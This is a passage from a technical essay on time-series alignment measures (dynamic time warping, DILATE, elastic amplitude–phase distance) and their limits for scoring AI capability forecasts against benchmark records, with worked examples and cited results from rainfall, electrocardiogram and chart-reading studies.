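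Paletta and colleagues normalise each series separately before matching. Because S is a scaled-down copy of F, this rescaling makes the two identical and removes the false delay, while L keeps its distortion of 0.16. Rescaling is a good remedy for curves with a clear bend, but it discards the size of the gain, which the scorer then has to report separately. It also fails on straight lines, as correlation does, because it makes a delayed line identical to the original.

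Derivative DTW matches rates of change instead of levels. In its simplest form, it compares F's gains of 10, 20, 20 and 10 with S's gains of 6, 12, 12 and 6, and correctly leaves them on the diagonal. When it compares F with L, four paths tie for the smallest total distance, and their distortion ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. As with correlating gains, noise is a problem, and a steady trend has no changes in slope to match. Samara and colleagues tried derivative and weighted versions on solar wind data, found the results ambiguous, and went back to standard DTW. They also concluded that some singularities are necessary, because two series that differ can't be aligned well without them.

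### Why DTW is not a true metric

A true metric obeys the triangle inequality: the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. DTW can violate this. Suppose a benchmark's scores are 20, 20, 20, 50, and two forecasters predicted 20, 50, 50, 50 and 30, 50, 50, 50. The DTW distance between the record and the first forecast is zero, although the forecast put the jump two steps too early. The distance between the two forecasts is 10, so the triangle inequality would limit the distance between the record and the second forecast to 10. That distance is actually 30, because each of the record's three scores of 20 has to be paired with a forecast score at least 10 points away.

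So a forecast can have a low DTW cost to a perfect forecast and still score badly. The zero is a second violation, because a true metric gives zero only to identical things. Despite both violations, a scorer can still use DTW to compare one forecast with one record, but shouldn't use DTW costs to infer how far apart two forecasts are, or apply clustering methods that assume a metric. The elastic distance is a true metric on curves when differences in timing are ignored.

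The Fréchet distance is similar to DTW but takes the largest difference along the path instead of the sum. It is usually pictured as the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog each walk along one of two curves without turning back. If only the scores count, the distance is 10 points for L and 24 for S, which in both cases is the gap between the final scores. Because the Fréchet distance ignores every pair except the worst, a forecast that is far off for one quarter can get the same distance as one that is equally far off for a year. For S, the warped path and the diagonal also give the same distance. A scorer can include differences in date, but then has to choose how many score points equal a month.

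The Hausdorff distance also ignores order. It is the largest gap between any point in either set and the nearest point in the other. A set of scores has the same Hausdorff distance to a record whether the scores rose or fell, so it is a poor choice for whole trajectories. It works better on sets of dates, and Le Guen and Thome use it to compare the dates on which the observed and predicted series change abruptly. F and S both change pace on dates 2 and 4, so the distance between them is zero. L changes pace on dates 2 and 3, so its distance from either is one step. Both results are right, but the measure ignores how large the changes are and whether the nearest date belongs to the same event.

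### Training models on shape and timing

Le Guen and Thome wanted to train neural networks to predict sudden changes. When the date of a jump is uncertain, a network trained on squared error predicts a gentle slope instead. Training on DTW produces sharp jumps, but possibly at the wrong time, since DTW penalizes a misplaced jump only slightly. Their training objective, DILATE, is a weighted sum of a DTW term for shape and a distortion term for timing. Both terms are smoothed because training needs a quantity that changes gradually as the predictions change.

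They tested it on three datasets. In the synthetic one, a network sees 20 time steps containing two peaks and has to predict the next 20, which contain a single step. The peaks determine the height of the step and roughly determine its position, apart from a random shift of up to three time steps. The other two datasets are 5,000 electrocardiograms, where the network predicts the last 56 of 140 points, and hourly road traffic in California, where it predicts a day from the preceding week. They trained a simple network and a recurrent one on each dataset with each of three objectives, and averaged the results over ten runs. These are the recurrent network's errors, where lower is better and each measure has its own units:

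| Dataset | Measure | Trained on squared error | Trained on DTW | Trained on DILATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Squared error | 1.10 | 2.31 | 1.21 |
| | DTW | 24.6 | 22.7 | 23.1 |
| | Distortion | 17.2 | 20.0 | 14.8 |
| Electrocardiograms | Squared error | 21.2 | 75.1 | 30.3 |
| | DTW | 17.8 | 17.1 | 16.1 |
| | Distortion | 8.27 | 27.2 | 6.59 |
| Traffic | Squared error | 0.89 | 2.22 | 1.00 |
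| | DTW | 24.6 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| | Distortion | 15.4 | 22.3 | 14.4 |

Training on DTW alone made the timing worse on every dataset. On the electrocardiograms, its distortion was more than three times that of training on squared error. Across both networks, DILATE had lower DTW error than training on squared error in all six comparisons (significantly so in five) and lower distortion in all six (significantly so in three). Its squared error matched that of training on squared error in only three. With the simple network on traffic data, its squared error was three times as high and its distortion only slightly lower.

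The DILATE objective combines DTW and distortion, so networks trained on it should do well on those two measures. Le Guen and Thome therefore also compared the recurrent networks on measures that are not part of the objective, including the Hausdorff distance between change dates. DILATE still beat squared error on these measures, but only by about 6% on the synthetic data, 2% on the electrocardiograms and 1% on traffic.

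DILATE finds the best path without penalizing warping, then measures how far that path departs from the diagonal. Le Guen and Thome kept the timing penalty out of the search, unlike bands and weighted DTW, because including it would make the path depend on both shape and timing errors, and neither term would measure one of them alone. On synthetic data, distortion was 14.8 for DILATE, 17.8 with a weighted penalty in the search and 19.6 with a band. The two combined versions had slightly lower DTW errors, 20.5 and 21.6 against 23.1 for DILATE, although Le Guen and Thome describe the three as similar in shape.

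The separation keeps the timing penalty from affecting the shape term, but errors in height can still affect the timing term because the path search uses only values, which is how S got a distortion of 0.12. On the five-point example, the combined version with a suitable penalty did better. A network in training can correct its heights over thousands of examples until the paths become reliable, but a scorer has one forecast whose heights are already wrong. Le Guen and Thome also found that training on the timing term alone made both shape error and squared error rise sharply, so the distortion index means little unless the shapes already match fairly well.

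### Charging for unmatched points

DTW must match every point, and it adds no extra penalty for matching one point to many. Berkane and Majumder (2026) tested how much this matters in practice in *EpiCurveBench*, a benchmark of 1,000 published epidemic charts from which AI models have to recover the underlying numbers. They grade the results with a score that aligns two series much as DTW does, but can skip a point for a fixed penalty of 1. The penalty for a matched pair is the difference between its two values as a share of the chart's vertical range, or 1 if that difference exceeds 1% of the range.

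They then checked how well their score and DTW predict errors that matter to epidemiologists. The table gives rank correlations, where −1 means a better score always goes with a smaller error. Each series counts once for every model that extracted it.

| Error in | Their score | DTW | Series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | −0.58 | −0.38 | 944 |
| Date of the peak | −0.51 | −0.15 | 10,512 |
| Height of the peak | −0.29 | −0.08 | 7,484 |

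DTW was nearly useless for predicting errors in the peak's date or height. Berkane and Majumder attribute this to truncated series. If a model extracts only the first few points of a chart, DTW can stretch them over the rest of the epidemic and still report a good match. The comparison is fair in that both scores used the same scaling and 1% threshold. They also ranked the four general-purpose models in the same order, so the gap penalty affected how informative the scores were about individual series more than which model ranked first.

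These are errors in reading charts, which have little in common with forecasting errors. Even the better score predicts the height of a peak only weakly. The 1% threshold would also be far too strict for capability forecasts. On the five-point example, with a vertical range of 100 points, it treats S's value of 26 against a forecast of 30 as completely wrong. L scores 0.67 out of 1 because four of its values match exactly and two points remain unmatched. For S, five alignments tie for the lowest cost. The diagonal gives 0.20 and the other four give 0.33, so the score depends on which alignment the program chooses.

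## The elastic distance and its amplitude and phase parts

DTW compares only scores, so it can hide a difference in height by changing the timing. Statisticians had the same problem aligning smooth curves by squared distance, and they developed the elastic distance to fix it. It compares the square roots of the curves' slopes and gives separate numbers for differences in height and in timing.

### How squared distance misleads

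The obvious way to align two curves f₁ and f₂ is to choose the warping function γ that minimizes ∫[f₁(t) − f₂(γ(t))]² dt. Time runs from 0 to 1 over the window, and γ also rises from 0 to 1.

Marron and colleagues try this on two bell-shaped peaks that fall on the same date and differ only in height, so neither should be warped. But a flexible warp cuts the squared distance from 0.500 to 0.024 by squeezing the taller peak's extra height into a spike so narrow that it adds almost nothing to the integral. *Elastic Bayesian Model Calibration* (2023) traces this "pinching problem" to a 1998 paper by Ramsay and Li.

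Pinching can erase nearly all of S's shortfall in the five-point example. If straight lines join the points, the squared distance between F and S is 821. A warp can make F follow S until just before the last date and then rise steeply from 56 to 80, which brings the squared distance close to zero. Warping S instead only reduces it to 415, because changing the dates cannot raise S above 56. So the result also depends on which curve the scorer warps.

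Warping both curves does not help, because F and S both start at 20, and two warps that hold them near 20 until the last moment also bring the squared distance close to zero. Warping each curve onto the other and adding the two distances treats the curves alike, but Srivastava, Wu and colleagues (2011) point out in *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric* that the sum is still not a proper distance.

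An analyst can limit pinching by penalising uneven warps or by allowing only simple ones, such as a constant shift. A constant shift can't pinch, and in the example with two peaks it correctly leaves both where they are. But it can't describe a delay that changes, and using a penalty means choosing its weight.

### The square-root slope

The elastic distance replaces each curve f with its square-root slope,

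q(t) = sign(f′(t)) · √|f′(t)|,

where f′ is the slope. A curve rising by 9 points a month has a square-root slope of 3, and one falling by 4 points a month has −2. The slope does not reveal the level at which the curve began, but anyone who also knows f(0) can recover the whole curve from q.

Warping changes the slope as well as the dates. By the chain rule, the slope of f(γ(t)) is f′(γ(t))·γ′(t), so the square-root slope of the warped curve is q(γ(t))·√γ′(t). If the same warp acts on both curves, the squared distance between their square-root slopes is

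∫[q₁(γ(t))√γ′(t) − q₂(γ(t))√γ′(t)]² dt
= ∫[q₁(γ(t)) − q₂(γ(t))]² γ′(t) dt
= ∫[q₁(s) − q₂(s)]² ds.

The second line takes out the common factor √γ′, which becomes γ′ when squared. The third substitutes s = γ(t), so that ds = γ′(t) dt. The warp γ no longer appears in the integral, so the distance is unchanged.

Only the square root has this effect. Comparing the scores themselves introduces no factor γ′, so squeezing part of the window reduces the weight of any difference there. Squeezing increases the weight when plain slopes are compared, because they introduce a factor γ′² and leave one γ′ over. Srivastava and colleagues derive the square root from the Fisher–Rao metric, which C. R. Rao introduced in 1945 to compare probability distributions. It is the only Riemannian metric that warping leaves unchanged.

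Pinching no longer makes the distance artificially small, because the integral of q² is the total amount that the curve rises and falls, which no warp can change. A spike that rises 20 points and comes back down contributes 40, whether it lasts a month or a minute. The distance is also the same whichever curve is warped. If γ is the best warp of f₂ onto f₁, applying its inverse to both curves leaves the distance unchanged and gives the best warp of f₁ onto f₂.

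Srivastava and colleagues also prove that a curve needs no warp to match a scaled copy of itself. For a warped square-root slope q̃₂, the squared distance to q₁ is

∫q₁² + ∫q₂² − 2∫q₁q̃₂.

The warp affects only the last term. Multiplying all the gains of f₁ by a constant also multiplies that term by a constant, so the best warp stays the same. Since a curve matches itself best with no warp, it also matches a larger or smaller copy best with no warp. This is true even of S, to which DTW assigned a false delay, but curves that only rise cause other difficulties for the elastic distance.

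### Amplitude, phase and translation

The elastic distance has three parts, where γ* is the best warp:

| Part | Formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | smallest value, over all warps γ, of √∫[q₁(t) − q₂(γ(t))√γ′(t)]² dt | square root of the score's unit |
| Phase | arccos ∫√γ*′(t) dt | radians, from 0 to π/2 |
| Translation | absolute value of f₁(0) − f₂(0) | the score's unit |

The amplitude distance is the difference that remains between the two curves after the best warp. The phase distance measures how far that warp is from no warp. The translation distance is the gap between the curves at the start, which their slopes don't capture.

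Since a warp γ rises from 0 to 1, γ′ integrates to 1, so √γ′ behaves like a point on a sphere of radius 1. Phase is the angle between that point and the point for no warping, where √γ′ is always 1. The square root is never negative, so all warps lie in the sphere's positive orthant, as *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (Tucker, Martinez and Laborde, 2022) describes. Two points in that region are at most a quarter turn, or π/2, apart.

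Take an invented year of rainfall. The observed rain climbs steadily from 1 mm a day on 1 January to 10 mm at mid-year, then falls back to 1 mm by 31 December. A climate model has rain climbing from 2 mm to 6 mm and back, with the peak 36.5 days late. To line up the peaks, the best warp runs through the model's rise at 1.2 times normal speed and through its fall at 0.8 times. The observed rain gains 9 mm and the model's gains 4 mm, so the three parts are:

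- Amplitude: √2 × (√9 − √4) = 1.4.
- Phase: arccos(½√1.2 + ½√0.8) = 0.10.
- Translation: 2 − 1 = 1 mm a day.

Moving the model's peak to the right date would reduce the phase to zero and leave the amplitude at 1.4. Making the model's rain heavier would change only the amplitude.

The amplitude distance is hard to interpret on its own because it uses square roots. A gain of 9 mm where the record has 16 mm also gives a distance of 1.4, although the shortfall is 7 mm instead of 5 mm. The difference in peak height, in ordinary units, is also worth reporting once the curves are aligned.

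The phase distance depends on γ′, which shows how fast the timing error is changing, and not on the size of the error, so it is not an average delay. If a warp alternates weekly between 1.5 and 0.5 times normal speed for a year, the timing error never exceeds three and a half days. But the phase distance is 0.26, more than twice that of the model whose peak was five weeks late.

The three parts have different units, so adding them would require choosing how much amplitude to treat as equal to one radian. Together they capture every difference between two curves, because the curves are identical when all three parts are zero.

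### A timing error in days

For most users, the warp itself is more useful than the phase distance. Let f₁ be the record and f₂ the forecast. Then γ(t) is the date on which the forecast reaches the stage that the record reached at t, and

γ(t) − t = predicted date − observed date.

This is the timing error with its usual sign, so it is positive when the forecast put an event too late. Multiplying it by the length of the window converts it to days. In the rainfall example, it is 0.1 × 365 = 36.5 days at mid-year and about 18 days at the start of April. A scorer can read it at any date, but it is zero at both ends of the window because the warp has to start at 0 and finish at 1.

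The search for the best warp uses dynamic programming, as DTW does. Here a warp is a chain of straight segments across a grid of the two curves' dates. Each segment's penalty is the squared difference between q₁ and q₂(γ(t))√γ′(t) along it, where γ′ is the segment's slope. According to *Generative Models for Functional Data using Phase and Amplitude Separation* (Tucker, Wu and Srivastava, 2012), this search finds the exact optimum among warps that stay on the grid.

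The method worked well in its developers' tests. Srivastava and colleagues generated 21 curves with two peaks whose heights varied but whose dates did not, and the method estimated almost no warping. When they deliberately distorted the dates of such curves, the alignment returned both peaks to their original positions. Tucker and colleagues aligned 131 sonar signals and reduced the variance between them by 47%. One older method reduced it by 16%, and another increased it by 4%.

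There is no agreed way to tell whether an alignment is right. On growth curves for 39 boys, a rival method left 0.45 of the original variance and the elastic method left 0.64, yet Srivastava and colleagues judged by eye that the rival's alignment was worse. On another dataset, a rival method matched the elastic method on all three of their criteria but badly distorted the curves. A small leftover error is therefore weak evidence that the estimated timing is correct.

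### Scoring climate models on rainfall

Climate scientists usually evaluate simulated rainfall with averages or date-by-date errors. *Sliced Elastic Distance for Evaluating Amplitude and Phase Differences in Precipitation Models* (Garrett, Harris and colleagues, 2023) uses the elastic distance instead. For each place on a global grid, the researchers took a weighted average of the rain within 750 km, which gave one curve over time for the observations and one for the model. They computed the elastic, amplitude and phase distances between the two curves at every place, then combined each into a global figure, weighted by area.

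They first tried the method on errors they had created. They took observed rainfall averaged over 1997–2014 and increased it by an amount that rose from 10% at the South Pole to 15, 20 or 25% at the North Pole. They also warped the calendar at three strengths, making the seasons early in the southern hemisphere and late in the northern. At the greatest strength, the rainfall for 2 July comes about 54 days late at the North Pole and 62 days early at the South Pole.

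They compared all nine combinations with the original. The amplitude distance grew with the change in rainfall and hardly responded to the change in timing, while the phase distance did the reverse. RMSE grew with both, so it could not be used to tell which change had caused the error. The estimated timing errors for 2 July were nearly identical to the true ones everywhere on the map.

This was a fairly easy test because each altered dataset was an exactly scaled and warped copy of the original, so a perfect separation was possible. Real models also get the shape of the seasons wrong.

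The separation failed when Garrett and colleagues averaged the rain over 7,500 km instead of 750 km. Averaging places whose seasons come at different times flattens the peaks, so the amplitude distance rose with the timing changes. Averaging many people's forecasts before aligning them with the record would cause the same problem. If each forecaster predicts a sharp rise but they disagree on the date, their average rises gradually.

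### Monsoon dates and changed rankings

Garrett and colleagues then scored 45 climate models against observed daily rainfall. For comparison, they included two reanalyses, ERA5 and NCEP, which reconstruct past weather by combining a weather model with observations. These are the global distances for the reanalyses and for the two models with the lowest amplitude distance:

| Dataset | Amplitude | Phase | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
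|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.578 | 0.264 | 1.467 | 1.065 |
| NCEP | 1.063 | 0.323 | 2.148 | 1.573 |
| NorESM2-MM | 0.978 | 0.344 | 1.945 | 1.443 |
| CESM2-WACCM | 1.045 | 0.353 | 2.012 | 1.493 |

ERA5 is best on every measure. NCEP is closer to the observed timing than any of the 45 models, but it is only average among them on RMSE and mean absolute error. This may be partly because its level is off. NCEP's translation distance is 1.605, compared with 0.940 for NorESM2-MM, and an error in level adds to RMSE on every date without affecting amplitude or phase.

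The ranking of the models changes too. AWI-CM-1-1-MR has the best timing of the 45 but is only in the middle on amplitude. For most models, RMSE gives a similar rank to the amplitude distance, so RMSE rank is a poor guide to timing. But models that do well on amplitude also tend to do well on phase, and the phase distances of all 45 lie between about 0.34 and 0.40, so many of the differences in rank are small. These phase distances are high compared with 0.10 for a peak five weeks late, probably because many small, changing shifts add up, as the alternating weeks did.

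The errors in days are easier to use. Garrett and colleagues defined the onset of the Indian summer monsoon as the first day on which rain exceeds half of its yearly maximum, and the retreat as the last such day. At a point in central India, the observed onset is 19 June and the retreat is 17 September. The two models with the worst global phase distances miss these dates in different ways:

| Model | Onset | Retreat | Length of season (observed: 90 days) |
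|---|---|---|---|
| IPSL-CM5A2-INCA | about 35 days late | about 18 days late | 73 days |
| ICON-ESM-LR | about 16 days early | about 39 days late | 145 days |

A single delay of about 26 days would summarize the IPSL model's timing error tolerably well. For ICON, a single delay of about 12 days would hide the main error, a rainy season that is 55 days too long. Earlier work on monthly data found that the IPSL model's monsoon was a month late, which supports the warp's estimate.

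These dates also affect how to interpret a common score, the average rainfall from June to September. A model can score badly because it simulates too little monsoon rain or because much of the rain falls after September. Garrett and colleagues found that the monsoon retreats late in several models, so some apparent shortages of rain may be errors of timing.

### Why rainfall suits the method

Each rainfall curve had a value for all 365 days, with each value averaged over 18 years. Garrett and colleagues still smoothed the curves first, because the method uses slopes, and small random daily changes can produce large slopes. *Functional Data Analysis* warns that smoothing can fail when a curve has only a few points, and that analysts who smooth first usually treat the result as if it were exact. The METR case has only four points. A frontier drawn as a staircase is even less suitable, since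 its slope is zero between releases and infinite at each one. A scorer has to replace the steps with a smoother curve, and the choice of curve partly determines the timing errors.

The window also covered a full yearly cycle. The warp matches 1 January in the model with 1 January in the record, which does little harm in India, where that date falls in the dry season. Garrett and colleagues acknowledge that rain can't move across the new year and that this may distort the alignment. The risk is greatest where the rainy season peaks around January, as in northern Australia. Capability forecasts usually have a similar problem because their windows tend to close in the middle of a rise.

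Finally, the monsoon comes and goes within the year. As with a wave, its height can be measured at the peak however late it arrives, and the warp can be fitted to both the rise and the fall.

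## Why rising curves resist the split, and what restores it

A frontier curve never falls, so it lacks the decline that elastic alignment can match in a curve of rainfall over a rainy season. The amplitude distance then reduces to a short formula that treats every difference in shape as a difference in timing.

### Only the total gain counts as amplitude

Suppose two rising curves f₁ and f₂ gain A and B points over the window. The square of a rising curve's square-root slope is just its slope, so ∫q₁² = A and ∫q₂² = B. Warping f₂ turns q₂ into q̃₂ but leaves the total at B. The squared distance after warping is therefore

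∫(q₁ − q̃₂)² = A + B − 2∫q₁q̃₂.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the last integral:

∫q₁q̃₂ ≤ √(∫q₁² · ∫q̃₂²) = √(AB).

The squared distance therefore cannot be less than A + B − 2√(AB) = (√A − √B)². Equality holds when q̃₂ is a constant multiple of q₁, which means that on every date the warped f₂ has completed the same share of its total gain as f₁. If neither curve has a flat stretch, a warp that achieves this always exists. It matches the date on which f₁ has made 10% of its gain with the date on which f₂ has made 10% of its own, and does the same for every other share. The amplitude distance is therefore exactly

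|√A − √B|.

The amplitude distance between two rising curves depends only on each curve's first and last scores. Suppose the forecast is 20, 30, 50, 70, 80 and the outcome is 20, 20, 20, 20, 80. Both gain 60 points, so the amplitude distance is zero. The whole difference counts as timing under the elastic distance, and the phase distance is 1.06 radians, about two-thirds of its maximum. Yet most people would say that a benchmark that stalls for three steps and then jumps 60 points has progressed differently from the forecast.

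The table adds an outcome that follows the forecast exactly, but at half the pace.

| Outcome | Scores | Amplitude | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, one step late | 20, 20, 30, 50, 70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| S, 60% of the gain | 20, 26, 38, 50, 56 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Half the pace | 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 | 2.27 | 0.21 |
| Stall and leap | 20, 20, 20, 20, 80 | 0 | 1.06 |

S is scored as intended, with an error of amplitude and none of timing. L has an amplitude distance of √60 − √50 = 0.67 only because the window closes before L catches up. If the window ran one step longer, with F staying at 80 and L reaching 80, the amplitude distance would be zero and the phase distance 0.64. The early close also distorts the estimated delay, because the warp has to match the two ends. It has L one step late on date 2, 0.9 steps late on date 3, 0.7 on date 4 and not late at all on date 5.

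The half-pace outcome shows that the correct result for S was partly luck. Its gain falls short only because of its pace, but it gets the largest amplitude distance in the table. When the ends of the window are fixed, the elastic distance counts any shortfall in the final score as amplitude, whatever caused it.

The result for S also depends on the scale. On a log scale, S no longer completes the same share of its gain as F on each date, and its phase distance rises from 0 to 0.08. Changing the scale can shift the date on which a curve completes a given share of its gain, although it doesn't shift the date on which the curve crosses a fixed score.

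### Flat stretches and jumps

When the record is flat while the forecast rises, the warp pauses. In the stall-and-leap outcome, it stays at the forecast's first date until date 4 and then runs through the entire forecast in one step. When the forecast is flat while the record rises, the warp would have to skip the flat stretch, which a continuous warp cannot do. It can only cross the stretch quickly, and because a faster crossing always fits better, there is no best warp.

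The solution is to re-time both curves and let each pause while the other crosses a flat stretch. *An Efficient Transport-Based Dissimilarity Measure for Time Series Classification under Warping Distortions* (2025) constructs such a pair of re-timings from the start and length of each flat region. *Shape-Preserving Treatment Effects for Functional Outcomes* also allows pauses, because otherwise two curves, such as a curve and a copy of it with a pause inserted, can count as different shapes even though the distance between them is zero. The drawback, as *Shape Analysis, Lebesgue Integration and Absolute Continuity Connections* (2019) notes, is that some warps can no longer be reversed, because undoing a pause would require a jump.

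Jumps in the record make the phase distance almost meaningless. A frontier drawn as a staircase makes all its gains instantly, so its phase distance from any continuous forecast is π/2, the maximum, however good the forecast was. If the scorer smooths the jumps, the distance depends on the amount of smoothing. Suppose a forecast rises steadily for a year and four releases each deliver a quarter of the predicted gain. Spreading each release over a day gives a phase distance of 1.47, while spreading each over a week gives 1.29. The dates on which the two curves complete each share of their gain hardly change with the smoothing, so those dates are what to report.

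### What a sample of similar curves can identify

Statisticians usually have many curves to align, which can contain information that a single pair does not. *Functional Registration and Local Variations* (Chakraborty and Panaretos, 2017) shows when the time warps can be determined from the sample of curves alone. In its model, each observed curve is an underlying curve run on its own clock. The clocks never stop or run backwards, and on average they match true time, so individual curves can be early or late, but they cannot all be late.

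Their main tool is the local variation measure. For each date, it adds up the sizes of all the rises and falls in a curve up to that date, ignoring their signs, and divides by the total for the whole window. For a rising curve, this is the share of the gain completed by that date. A warp can shift movement between dates but cannot change the total.

Their theorem covers underlying curves of the form ξ·φ(t), where φ is a fixed curve without flat stretches and ξ is a random scale factor. The distribution of the observed curves then determines φ, the scale factors and the distribution of the warps, except that φ and ξ could both change sign. Dividing each curve's movement by its total movement cancels the scale factor, so all the underlying curves have the same local variation. If the observed curves complete, say, half of their movement on different dates, the difference must therefore come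 from the warps. Averaging those dates over the sample gives the common schedule. For example, if three benchmarks complete half of their gains after 10, 12 and 17 months, the common schedule puts that point at 13 months, and the benchmarks are three months early, one month early and four months late.

The theorem also works for rising curves. *Non parametric estimation of the structural expectation of a stochastic increasing function* (2008) converts curves that rise and fall into strictly increasing ones without changing their warps. The assumption that all the curves have the same shape makes the split possible.

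Chakraborty and Panaretos show with a counterexample how little it takes to lose this. Let the window run from 0 to 1, and suppose every underlying curve is a straight line with a random slope. Each curve runs on one of two clocks, chosen with equal probability:

f(t) = (3t + t²)/4 and g(t) = (5t − t²)/4.

Their average is t, as the model requires. By date t, a curve on clock f has completed a share (√(9 + 16t) − 3)/2 of its gain, and a curve on clock g has completed (5 − √(25 − 16t))/2. If benchmarks each gain 60 points over two years, the half on clock f have gained 33.7 points after one year and the half on clock g have gained 26.3, where a straight line would have gained 30.

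One explanation is that all the benchmarks improve steadily, but half run up to a month and a half ahead of schedule and the rest up to a month and a half behind. The other is that there are no timing errors, but half the benchmarks start fast and slow down while the rest start slowly and speed up. Both explanations fit every curve exactly, so adding more benchmarks or testing more often would not help us choose between them. We can rule out the second only by assuming in advance that all the curves have the same shape.

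Chakraborty and Panaretos construct similar counterexamples for more restricted models, in which all the underlying curves are polynomials or cubic splines. They also show that a small departure from a common shape causes only a limited error in the estimated warps, so the assumption does not have to hold exactly. But their estimates need far more data than a capability forecast provides. Their simulations used 50 curves measured at 101 points each, and 250 curves when the measurements contained noise.

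### One forecast and one outcome

Panaretos and Zemel (2016) point out in *Amplitude and Phase Variation of Point Processes* that separating amplitude from phase in a single curve is not a well-defined problem without further assumptions. For example, when Chakraborty and Panaretos' method is applied to a single record, it averages the dates of only that curve, so the common schedule is the record's own and the timing error is always zero. If the forecast and the record were treated as a sample of two, the method would divide the timing difference equally between them.

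A scorer would normally use the forecast as the schedule instead. But a strictly rising forecast can be warped and rescaled to fit any strictly rising record perfectly, so no observation could show that the result was wrong. In a regression, a poor fit would at least show that the model was wrong.

A sample of records does not entirely solve this either, because the model assumes that the clocks are right on average. If progress on every benchmark is four months late, the common schedule is also four months late, and every record appears to be on time. Chakraborty and Panaretos show that their theorem fails without this assumption, and that the underlying requirement is knowing the objective time scale. A scorer who compares the common schedule with the forecast again has only a single pair of curves.

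### When the window closes too early

Most alignment methods assume that both curves cover the whole process. Bauer, Scheipl and colleagues (2021), in *Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data*, show that this assumption often gives nonsensical results for unfinished curves. In one of their simulations, the standard elastic method implausibly stretches the time around an unfinished curve's peak. They worked with 30-second simulated earthquake recordings, many of which stop while the ground is still moving.

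Their solution lets the warp start or end at any point of the process and penalizes changes to the overall duration. They tested it on samples of 100 humped curves, cutting off each curve at a random point in the last 40% or 70% of the window. Methods that allowed for unfinished curves recovered the true durations better than the other methods, but they did not consistently recover amplitude better.

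For a frontier curve, freeing the end point makes any shortfall in the final score count as timing instead of amplitude. L matches the first three steps of F perfectly, so its amplitude distance is zero and it is one step late at the end, which is correct. But S matches the first 2.3 steps of F, up to a score of 56, so its amplitude distance is also zero and it is counted as 1.7 steps late.

A penalty on the duration gives an intermediate result, but it cannot get both outcomes right. Adding a penalty of any strength to the elastic distance moves the end of S further than the end of L, because S falls further short of the forecast. S therefore looks later than L at the end of the window, although only L has a delay. Bauer and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the subject to set the penalty's strength. Physics can indicate how much the speed of seismic waves plausibly varies, but someone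 scoring AI forecasts was hoping to learn the plausible range of speeds for AI progress.

### What each repair assumes

Every repair adds information that the two curves do not contain, so it is fair to judge each one by whether that information is likely to be true.

The most transparent rule allows only a delay and a pace. It assumes that the timing error is constant or grows steadily, and this assumption is testable because the fit can fail. If the outcome were 20, 50, 50, 50, 80, even the best combination of a delay and a pace would leave an RMSE of about 9 points. Bauer and colleagues describe earlier work with a much tighter limit on pace, which allowed time to stretch or shrink by no more than about 10%. That limit would exclude the pace of 0.65 estimated for AI 2027. *A Stochastic Process Model for Time Warping Functions* (2022) is looser. It lets the pace vary but keeps the slope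 of each warp within bounds, so progress can slow down but never stop. The straight-line ambiguity remains under all of these rules.

Penalising warps does much less to separate timing from magnitude than it seems to. Chakraborty and Panaretos consider penalties both for departing from calendar time and for bending sharply, and construct infinitely many explanations that fit the same curves perfectly with penalties arbitrarily close to zero. Choosing the smallest penalty then means choosing the explanation with the least warping, whether or not it is true. In the five-point example, the elastic distance between F and L is 3.66 with no warping and 0.67 with free warping, so the strength of the penalty determines where in that range the amplitude distance lies. A penalty is reasonable if the scorer has a good independent reason to think timing errors are small.

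Comparing growth rates instead of levels gives a rising curve a peak to align, which is why Marron and colleagues study how fast children grow rather than how tall they are. But a change of pace also changes the height of that peak. If the record is F(γ(t)), its growth rate is F′(γ(t))·γ′(t), so halving the pace delays the peak and halves its height. An alignment of growth rates would therefore show a slow pace as both a delay and a smaller peak. Marron and colleagues interpret a similar link in children, between early growth spurts and strong ones, as a fixed capacity for growth that children use up on different schedules. Children with equal total growth differ only in phase on height curves, but they also differ in amplitude on growth-rate curves. Growth rates are the better choice if the timing error is mostly a delay and the scores are frequent and precise enough to show a peak.

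A scorer can also align the forecast with the record at known events. This assumes that an event marks the same stage in both, and it determines the timing only at the event itself. Chakraborty and Panaretos prove the second point by showing that, for humped curves whose peaks are known to coincide, many different warps still fit between the start, the peak and the end. Kim, Chkrebtii and Kurtek (2022), in *Sequential Bayesian Registration for Functional Data*, add that specifying events reliably is often difficult and slow. A capability curve rarely has usable events, so the scorer has to take them from elsewhere, such as the opening of a planned data centre. Most of the growth in computing power that AI 2027 predicted arrived roughly on time. If capability depended only on computing power, low benchmark scores would then suggest a smaller gain rather than a delay. That is a big assumption,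 since capability also depends on research ideas, which may have been late.

Using several benchmarks is more promising, provided they share one clock. With one benchmark and four scores after the start, a scorer has to estimate five unknowns (four clock readings and one gain). A second benchmark adds four scores but only one unknown, its own gain. With eight scores and six unknowns, the explanation can fail to fit the scores.

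Suppose the first benchmark turns out like S. A slower clock can reproduce S exactly if it reads 0, 0.6, 1.4, 2 and 2.3 steps on the five dates. If a second benchmark should rise mostly in the first step, the two explanations make very different predictions for it:

| Date | Forecast for second benchmark | Same slow clock | 60% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
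| 3 | 50 | 44 | 34 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 | 37 |
| 5 | 60 | 51.5 | 40 |

By date 3 the predictions differ by 10 points, which might be visible even in noisy scores. The test fails if both forecasts are straight lines or if one is a scaled copy of the other, because the second benchmark then adds no information about timing.

The assumption of a shared clock is doubtful, however. When the AI Futures Project first graded AI 2027, its multipliers ranged from 0.17 to about 1.16, although wrong starting levels explain part of that range. Even if one clock fit every benchmark, that would not show whether the underlying capability was late or had made a smaller gain. The index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats all scores as functions of one underlying capability. If that is right, whenever this capability is below the forecast, for either reason, every benchmark score matches the one predicted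 for the same earlier date. Agreement between benchmarks is still good evidence that a shortfall is general rather than specific to one benchmark.

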